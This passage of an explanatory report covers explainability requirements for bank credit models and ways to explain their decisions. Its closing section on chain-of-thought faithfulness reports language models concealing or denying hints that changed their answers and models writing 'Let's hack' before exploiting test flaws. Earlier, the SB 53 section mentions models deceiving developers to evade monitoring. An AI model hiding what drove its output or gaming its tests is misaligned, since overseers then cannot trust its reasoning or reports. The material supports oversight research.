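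The regulators expect a bank to understand the design, development data and performance of the models it buys, even though they acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. They have recommended checks that a bank can do without seeing inside the model. SR 11-7 advised banks without full access to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how the output changes) and on benchmarking, and the 2026 text recommends continued monitoring and outcomes analysis.

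The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism" by itself. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift to a more flexible approach, with a narrower definition of a model. In the same month, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

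### Another document for the language model

If the lender were a large American bank, the April guidance would cover its scoring model but not the language model that reads the statements. A footnote excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because both are new and changing quickly. Validators could still check the language model indirectly, because its summary is an input to the scoring model and they are supposed to assess the quality of a model's inputs.

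Regulators knew they had left a gap. In May, an OCC report named "lack of explainability" as a governance problem for advanced AI and described the industry's validation methods as still evolving (Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). In September, a group representing state banking authorities, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own material for examiners, containing questions to ask about AI, documents to request and a scheme for ranking risks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). By October, federal regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, two people told Reuters (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

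The OCC (2026) then issued a framework for examiners on 4 November. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", the federal government's term for AI since an executive order in October, so the term covers ordinary chatbots too. The framework ranks uses mainly by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system does without a human. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that drafts internal memos.

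Explainability is one factor in the ranking. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the test as whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that meets its legal obligations, such as the notice that Regulation B requires when a bank refuses credit. The bank must be able to give the applicant the true main reasons for the refusal, but it doesn't have to know how billions of parameters produced the summary of her statements.

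The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top risk tier and AI-assisted underwriting (assessing whether to grant a loan) in the second. The loan case probably belongs in the second tier, because an officer sees the score before the lender refuses. If the lender removed the officer and let the system decide instantly, the same two models would move up a tier.

For riskier uses, the OCC suggests tighter limits on what the system can do alone, more testing and more substantive human oversight. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that reviewers may need enough expertise, information and authority to reject what the system proposes, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine their oversight. The AI Act is much less specific about workload.

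According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a bank's language model once may not be enough when its outputs vary or a third party can change it. The bank may need to repeat its tests after each update. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that the bank should also keep enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. Greenberg Traurig add that the bank generally stays accountable for models it buys, even when its software vendor gets the model from another company with which the bank has no contract.

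The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It states that a bank's existing legal obligations still apply when it uses AI. Extra monitoring can therefore make up for an incomplete understanding of a model when an examiner is worried about losses, but the bank must still tell applicants why it refused them.

### Canada, and models that set a bank's capital

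Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), covers all of these models in one document, Guideline E-23. OSFI published the guideline in 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks and insurers of every size, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so it would cover both models in the loan case.

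Each institution has to give its models a risk rating based on factors such as complexity, autonomy and effects on customers. The rating determines how much review, approval and monitoring a model gets. The American regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance because these technologies are new. Under the Canadian guideline, a language model's complexity should raise its risk rating and lead to stricter controls. The guideline is a set of principles, so the bank still has a lot of discretion over how much explanation is enough for a given use.

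Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue for making this kind of trade-off explicit. They suggest that supervisors could accept a model with limited explainability if it performs better than the alternatives and the bank has adequate safeguards. A strict explainability requirement might force the bank to use a simpler model that makes worse predictions. The argument is stronger for detecting stolen cards than for deciding on loans. A bank soon finds out which card alerts were wrong, but it mostly doesn't find out which loan refusals were, so it is harder to check the claim that an opaque model performs better on loans.

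They are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the funding a bank must have to absorb losses, because an error could leave the bank short in a crisis. They suggest that supervisors could restrict complex AI models to certain types of risk and lending, or apply an output floor. Supervisors can use these measures to limit the damage a model can do without having to understand it. An output floor sets a minimum capital requirement as a percentage of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 million and the floor is 72.5%, the bank must hold at least €72.5 million even if its own model calculates €50 million.

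### What frontier developers report

The company that supplies the language model may also have to report to an authority under rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. These rules are meant for much larger harms than a mistaken refusal.

In the EU, providers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider that signs up to the chapter must send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

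The report describes the model's capabilities and its propensities, or behavioural tendencies. It also explains how the provider intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should prioritise conflicting instructions and what it should refuse to do. The provider must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can form its own view of the results.

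California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident, of certain kinds, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

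Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. One type of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. To recognise such a case, a developer needs evidence of what the model was doing and perhaps why, but the law doesn't specify what that evidence should be.

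Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. SB 53 doesn't mention this reasoning, and the EU code lists transparency into it only as an example of an emerging safety measure, so providers may use something else. Neither document requires developers to keep a model's reasoning readable or to show that the reasoning is faithful.

Neither requires an explanation of individual outputs. A model overlooking a salary is far below the thresholds for an incident, and incident reports go to the AI Office and the Office of Emergency Services, which don't supervise banks. The lender's supervisor could read whatever the developer publishes but would learn little about how often the model misreads a bank statement.

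### What each authority accepts

| Supervisor | Main question | Evidence accepted | Fallback when no explanation is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority under the AI Act (for banks, usually the financial supervisor) | Can staff interpret the system's outputs and intervene? | Instructions for use, logs, the technical file and test results | None specified; the provider must show in some other way that staff can interpret the outputs |
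| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, for scoring models | Is the model well designed, and does it perform as expected? | Design records, interpretability measures and comparisons with real outcomes | Benchmarking, outcomes analysis and monitoring |
| OCC, for generative and agentic AI | Do the controls match the harm a failure could cause? | Tests, records of AI actions and human review with real authority | Less autonomy and more oversight, but the bank must still give true reasons for refusing credit |
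| OSFI (Canada) | Does the institution manage each model according to its risk? | Risk ratings, documentation, review and monitoring | A higher risk rating and stricter controls |
| EU AI Office | Are the model's systemic risks acceptable? | Model reports with evaluations, sample outputs and intended behaviour | Evidence from behavioural tests; the code requires no explanation of individual outputs |
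| California Office of Emergency Services | Has a critical safety incident occurred, and what risks come from internal use? | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | None needed, because SB 53 doesn't require explanations of outputs |

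## Explaining a decision by its inputs

European and American laws require the lender to give true reasons for a refusal, but the lender must work out how to get those reasons from its scoring model. The best-known methods explain a score by the inputs behind it, such as the applicant's income and debts. A feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for the score. A counterfactual explanation states which change to the inputs would have led to approval. The lender could also choose a scoring model that people can read directly.

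The missing salary would complicate the arithmetic, so we use a second applicant to the same lender. He earns €24,000 a year and owes €30,000, and the lender has both figures right. His score is also 0.10. For simplicity, we assume the scoring model uses only income and debt.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

It is hard to say how much of a low score is due to debt, because the effect of debt may depend on income. A debt of €30,000 might greatly lower the score of someone who earns €24,000 a year but hardly change the score of someone who earns €90,000.

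The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953, for games in which several players earn a sum together and have to divide it. Let the players join one at a time and note how much each adds to the total on joining. Repeat this for every possible order, and give each player the average of what they added. For the inputs of a model, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

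Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and S is any group of the other inputs, with |S| members. The term v(S) is the average score when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that average when input i is added. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The sum runs over every possible S.

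In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this formula into a method called SHAP. Most models can't run with an empty field, so in practice SHAP fills it with values from other people's records, which form the baseline. To find the average score when only the man's income is known, a program keeps his €24,000, inserts the debts of many baseline applicants in turn, and averages the scores.

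The lender could use all applicants as the baseline, or only those it approved. In this example, the approved applicants have higher incomes than the rest but similar debts.

| Inputs known | Average score, baseline of all applicants | Average score, baseline of approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Income only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Debt only | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

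The first baseline is all applicants, whose average score is 0.50. Adding his income first lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of -0.10. Adding it after his debt lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.10, a change of -0.20. Income's share is the average of these two changes, -0.15. Debt changes the score by -0.20 when added first and by -0.30 when added second, so its share is -0.25. The two shares add up to -0.40, the whole gap between 0.50 and his score of 0.10, and debt is the main reason for the refusal because its share is larger.

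With approved applicants as the baseline, income changes the score by -0.40 or -0.50, depending on the order, so its share is the average, -0.45. Debt's share is still -0.25, so income is now the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley's formula divides a score in a way that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output, a missing input's share must be zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof assumes that a method of filling in missing inputs has already been chosen, so the lender can't use it to decide on a baseline.

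The calculation also requires much more computation as inputs are added. Two inputs form four combinations, and 20 form more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of combinations and estimates all the shares at once with a weighted regression. Combinations with very few or nearly all of the inputs get the highest weights. If every combination were included, the regression would give the exact Shapley values.

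A common shortcut is to fill in the missing inputs as if they were unrelated to the known ones. A program might then have the model score a man who earns €24,000 a year and has a surgeon's mortgage, even though nobody like that has ever applied. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that when inputs were strongly correlated, accounting for the correlation changed the shares greatly. Inputs may even determine each other, as a credit card's balance and limit determine the percentage used. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), Sudjianto and Burakov treat these three as a single input, because changing one without the others would create a record no applicant could have.

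### Choosing whom to compare him with

Defenders of Shapley values don't think the two answers in the loan example contradict each other. According to *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), a user should choose the baseline to fit the question. The man's debt mainly explains why he scored lower than applicants in general, while his income mainly explains why other people got a loan and he didn't.

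This reply is mathematically convincing, but refusal letters rarely include the question being answered. "The main reason was your income" sounds like a fact about him alone, but it also depends on the people he is compared with. The lender could also try several baselines and report the reason it prefers. American rules would not necessarily prevent this, because Regulation B lets the lender choose between two comparison groups.

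Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in simulated credit-bureau data. One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. When the researchers compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, her late payment contributed most to her low score. They then compared her with narrowly passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers. This group used only 27% of their credit on average, and her credit use now contributed most. We can't tell from the simulation how often this would happen with real refusals.

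A lender can also use one reference record instead of a whole group. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies this version of Shapley values, called Baseline Shapley, to credit refusals. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* cites advice from Google to use a single reference only when it is informative. An applicant who scored just above 0.50 would probably be an informative reference, but an invented person with zero income and zero debt would not.

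Even with a sensible baseline, an input can account for a large share of the score without being strong evidence of risk. Sudjianto and Burakov measure the strength of the evidence separately, by comparing the estimated chance of default with and without the input, given the rest of the record. In their illustration, adding someone's credit use raises the estimate from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. If the same financial trouble was already evident from late payments, credit use might add almost nothing to the estimate and still account for a large share of the score. The attribution would then be a correct explanation of what the model did, but a loan officer who read it as a list of warning signs would count the same trouble twice.

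### Fitting a straight line near the applicant

LIME, a slightly older method, examines how the score changes close to the applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, including those for text and images. Applied to the loan, it goes roughly like this:

1. A program creates several thousand variants of the man's application by changing his income and debt at random.
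2. It runs the scoring model on each variant.
3. It gives each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real application and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a linear formula to the scores by minimising the weighted sum of the squared errors. If there are many inputs, it first selects a few to keep the formula short.

If the fitted formula adds 0.02 to the score for every extra €1,000 of income and subtracts 0.05 for every extra €1,000 of debt, those two numbers are the explanation.

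The lender doesn't need a baseline of other applicants for this, but it has to choose σ. If σ is large, the line averages over variants very unlike the man, for which the model may behave differently. Lundberg and Lee object that because LIME's settings are rules of thumb, its shares may not add up to the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is strongly curved even near the applicant, there may be no straight line that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the sampled variants and showing the result to the user.

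LIME has helped developers find serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The developers didn't need an exact ranking of the inputs to see that something was wrong. A lender writing a refusal letter needs a more accurate ranking, because it has to name the few inputs that mattered most for one person, and the wrong order can lead it to give the wrong reasons.

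### When the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had read two explanations concerning the same loan. A bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

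The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs. Two of their four datasets were tables. COMPAS describes criminal defendants with seven inputs, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20. The other two contained news articles and images.

On COMPAS, the methods agreed more about which five inputs mattered most than about their order. Some of that agreement was guaranteed, because any two lists of five chosen from seven inputs share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, a simple formula that lenders have used for decades. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, however, LIME and Kernel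 SHAP ranked large patches of each picture almost identically (a correlation of about 0.90).

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses about resolving these conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The sample was small, and about half of it came from universities.

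The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. SHAP divides the gap between a score and a baseline, while a gradient shows the effect of a tiny change. In the loan example, near the applicant's values, the score responds more to €1,000 of debt than to €1,000 of income, yet income has the larger Shapley share when the baseline is approved applicants. Both calculations are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would give a lender more consistent reasons, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

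Closely related inputs cause a different kind of instability. If high earners in the lender's data nearly always pay high rents, one model may rely on income and an equally accurate one on rent. An applicant could then receive a different main reason after the lender retrains its model, even though her finances have not changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with such inputs no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and reports that the most important input changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. SHAP correctly computes the values for each model, so the paper does not treat the instability as an error in SHAP. One remedy is to give shares to groups of inputs, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) does. "Your income and rent together" would be a more stable reason, though a less specific one.

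### Models built to mislead

Someone can also make these methods fail deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated as heavily as possible while their explanations looked harmless. One model judged applicants in the German Credit dataset purely by gender. LIME and SHAP both run a model on artificial records that often look unlike real ones, so someone can build a model that discriminates only on the real ones.

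This requires a dishonest developer, so it doesn't show that an honest lender's explanations are wrong. It matters most to a supervisor, who can't treat a harmless-looking attribution as proof that a model is fair. Comparing the model's decisions on real applications from men and women would expose the gender rule without any attribution. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence. Sovrano and colleagues rate SHAP 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation and LIME 1. The SHAP rating seems high, given that Slack and colleagues fooled both methods.

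### What an attribution can't predict

An applicant who reads that his income lowered his score will probably conclude that earning more would raise it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this doesn't follow.

A model with a single input is enough to see why. Suppose the lender scored people on income alone, with a baseline average of 0.50 and a score of 0.10 for this man. SHAP's shares must add up to the difference between his score and the baseline, so income gets -0.40. It gets the same share whether a small pay rise would improve his score or make it worse because the model has an odd dip just above his income. Nobody could use the attribution to tell the two models apart.

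The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. "Complete" means that the shares add up to the gap between the score and the baseline average. "Linear" means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. If someone uses such an attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an applicant, the worst-case rate of recognising the first behaviour plus the worst-case rate of recognising the second can't exceed 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

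The proof needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values of the input outside the neighbourhood under study, which a single distant training record can provide. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a different one further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the usual methods recover the behaviour correctly. A lender could also rule out the odd dip by training its model so that the score never falls when income rises.

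A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers tested neural networks on five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three sets of images. They checked, for example, whether attributions showed if raising an input would raise or lower the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but nobody could have known in advance when they would. The study didn't test boosted decision trees, the type of credit model that Sudjianto and Burakov examine, so its experimental results may not apply to them.

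Mathematically, a Shapley value only divides up a gap, as defenders can point out, but people also use the values to predict the effect of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. The lender may therefore report that debt accounted for -0.25 of the gap, as long as it names the baseline, but it shouldn't base advice on that number.

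To give an applicant advice, an organization can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach whenever the user has a precise question. Checking one input for one applicant takes only a handful of runs, but a strong guarantee takes many more. In their example, finding out with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs, provided the model's output can't jump too abruptly. That is manageable for a small scoring model but could be expensive for a language model whose provider charges for every use.

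### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation comes from running the model in this way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. Their method looks for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired score y′:

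minimise over x′, while increasing λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, f(x′) is the imaginary applicant's score and d measures the distance between the real and imaginary applicants. The first term penalises missing the target, which is 0.50 for the loan, and the second penalises unnecessary changes. A program solves the problem for one value of λ, raises λ to penalise missing the target more heavily, and repeats until the score is close enough. It starts from several random points because a search can get stuck on a solution that isn't the nearest. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

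The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. An extra €1,000 of income and an extra year in a job have no common unit, so the paper suggests this formula:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much the input typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ widely on that input. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce solutions that alter only a few inputs, which makes the solutions easier to explain.

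A poor choice of distance can produce impossible values. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but with an ordinary squared distance the program returned values such as 0.3 and -0.4. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of -1.6 and 8.4.

The same experiment also shows how counterfactuals can help detect discrimination. If a counterfactual changes someone's race to get a different result, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race had no effect, because it describes only one way to get a different result. According to the paper, large statistical comparisons are likely to be better at finding systematic bias.

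The man with the €30,000 debt would reach a score of 0.50 with either €20,000 more income or €8,000 less debt. Which of these two simple counterfactuals should the lender report?

The distance formula's answer is not very helpful, because it depends on how much other people's incomes differ, which has little to do with what he can do. If the typical deviation is €10,000 for income and €5,000 for debt, the income change has a distance of 2.0 and the debt change 1.6, so the program reports the debt change. If the typical deviation for income is €15,000 instead, the income change has a distance of only 1.3, and the program reports that. The two changes are equally near when incomes vary 2.5 times as much as debts.

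For him, earning €20,000 more would mean nearly doubling his pay. Paying off €8,000 over two years would take about €330 a month, which is hard on his income but imaginable. If the letter could include only one counterfactual, the debt would be the better choice. But the lender doesn't know his circumstances. The applicant may be about to start a better job, or he may already be paying as much as he can. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend offering several different counterfactuals for this reason, and the lender should report both.

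It should also not present either as a promise. The calculation changes one input and keeps the others fixed, but a man who pays off a debt from his savings will have less saved. The lender might also retrain its model or raise its threshold before he applies again.

The easiest change that would reverse a refusal may not involve the main reason for it. Compared with approved applicants, the man's income did most to lower his score, but he could get approved with a smaller change in euros to his debt than to his income. An American lender must state its principal reasons, so it can't send him only a counterfactual. If it sends both, it should explain why it gives his income as the main reason but suggests paying off debt.

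### Models that people can read

The lender could avoid much of this by using a simpler model. As Lundberg and Lee put it, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Anyone with a traditional credit scorecard can add up an applicant's points by hand.

Even after someone reads the card, the reasons to report depend on the choice of comparison group. For a linear model with unrelated inputs, an input's SHAP share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison group's average.

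Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation produced after the fact can't match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. Some people will therefore get a wrong account of the decision made about them. She also argued that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, contrary to common belief, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as those in a loan application. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is readable. She suggested that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs as well.

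*The Attribution Impossibility* also traces unstable attributions to the existence of many equally good models. Having many such models makes it harder to explain a single opaque one, but it gives Rudin's lender more to choose from.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Rudin's main example is a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as the commercial COMPAS system. In credit, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods in 2015 and found that several predicted defaults better than logistic regression. That counts against the traditional scorecard, but some readable models are more flexible, such as those that use a separate curve for each input and add up the results.

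Sudjianto and Burakov describe a difference between borrowers that a scorecard may miss. The scorecard assigns the same value to using 85% of available credit whether the borrower has a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. Boosted trees can treat the two borrowers differently. How much this helps depends on the lender's data, so it makes sense to build both kinds of model and compare them on the same past loans. If the boosted trees perform only slightly better, the lender has a weak case for using an opaque model on people who are entitled to reasons.

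A readable model can still be unfair. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell cite a study in which choosing inputs that people considered fair made the model slightly more racist and less accurate.

The lender has no such choice for the other model in the loan system. A scorecard is readable because each input means something on its own, but a line on a bank statement often doesn't. "Miller 1,050.00" could be a salary, a refund or a loan from a friend, depending on the other lines. A language model can often work out which, but nobody knows how to write that ability as a list of rules short enough to read. Researchers have built language models that pass part of their computation through concepts with human-readable names, but large neural networks still perform the computation before and after those concepts.

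A readable scorecard would therefore not have revealed the first applicant's missing salary. LIME can highlight the words that most affect a text model's output, but Krishna and colleagues found that the methods disagree severely on text. The lender might do better to have the language model only list every payment with its line number, and let ordinary software add them up. The model would be as opaque as before, but the loan officer could check the list against the statements and see that one salary was missing.

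## What a language model's written reasoning shows about its decision

The chain of thought that the lender's language model writes before its answer may include a rough list of payments, even if no one asked for one. For the first applicant, the model might have listed only two salary payments, added them to get €4,200, and divided by three months to get €1,400 a month.

The loan officer could also ask the model afterwards why it put the applicant's income at €1,400. It might give a reasonable-sounding reply, such as that she seems to have been out of work in the second month. The model would generate that reply to fit the statements, its own summary and the officer's question, without looking up a record of how it arrived at the figure.

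### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A language model generates each word from all the words before it, so reasoning written before an answer (the chain of thought) can affect the answer. For example, once the model has written that a total is €4,200, it can use that figure to work out the average. An explanation requested after a decision can't have affected it. The chain of thought is therefore better evidence of why the model made the decision, but it may still leave out the real cause.

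To produce each word, a language model does a great deal of computation that its written reasoning doesn't show. The prompt alone may determine the answer, so that the model would have given the same one without the reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested for this in Anthropic's Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

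Training doesn't guarantee an honest account either. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a correct answer to a maths problem. If honest and misleading reasoning lead to the same answer, they earn the same reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that when someone merely prompts an ordinary model to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output.

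### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of an answer, so they plant one and check whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, to favour a particular answer. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which later reasoning models denied seeing hints that they had used.

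Young's version of the experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

The result is a simple fraction:

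faithfulness rate = influenced answers with an acknowledged hint / all influenced answers

Suppose the hint moves 30 out of 100 answers to C, and the model acknowledges the hint in 21 of those. The rate is 21/30, or 70%. The other 70 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

The two runs differ only in the hint, so the hint probably caused the change in the answer. Some answers may still change by chance. Young used the least random setting to limit this, but recorded only one answer without a hint for each model and question.

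The published rates vary widely, even for the same model:

| Study | Model | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans (2025) | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic's 2025 study | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

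In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans found that reasoning models described the cues much more reliably than any of the ordinary models they tested. The Anthropic study, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, used six types of hint, and its results were less encouraging. Young adapted those six types for 12 models with public parameters and, from 498 questions, obtained 10,276 answers that the hints had influenced.

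DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rates of 39%, 59% and 75% can't all describe a fixed property of the model. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, that the model may have changed since, and that the studies judged acknowledgement differently. A supervisor would learn little from a provider's percentage without also seeing the hints and the judging rules.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the judging rules. Young's main judge, another language model, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and accepted any match. For the professor hint, the main judge rated 53.9% of the reasoning faithful, and the second procedure rated 97.3% faithful. The two can disagree when a model mentions the professor, says it will work the problem out independently, and still ends up at the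 professor's answer.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. When a hint influenced the answer, models acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases if it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% if it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The second type is a concern for lenders because a note such as "refused last year" in an applicant's file could influence a model in the same way.

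Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may leave it out simply because answers to multiple-choice questions are often too short to include background. Either way, a lender that kept only the final answers would lose most of this evidence.

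### When an omission matters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can leave something out and still be correct about everything it includes. A model might take a professor's suggestion, check it with a valid calculation, and report only the calculation.

This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation. It is less useful to a lender, because the omitted factor may have decided the case. Under Regulation B, a refusal notice that left out a principal reason would be unlawful even if everything else in it were true.

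*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for such omissions in a setting close to the loan case. A language model plays a loan officer and approves or rejects applications from a set of 2,500 synthetic ones. The method reports a feature of the applications as a hidden bias only if it shifts the model's decisions by more than chance would explain and the model largely fails to mention it in its reasoning. A lender could use this method on a model it doesn't trust, because the evidence of bias comes from comparing decisions, and the reasoning is used only to check whether the model disclosed the bias.

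### Monitorability

Written reasoning can be useful without fully explaining what caused a decision. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploit flaws in their tests often write things like "Let's hack" first, which lets a reader catch the cheating.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It is a weaker standard than faithfulness, because the reasoning can omit many causes as long as it contains enough to reveal the behaviour. But a high score in a hint experiment doesn't guarantee monitorability. Young cites work by Austin Meek and colleagues in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

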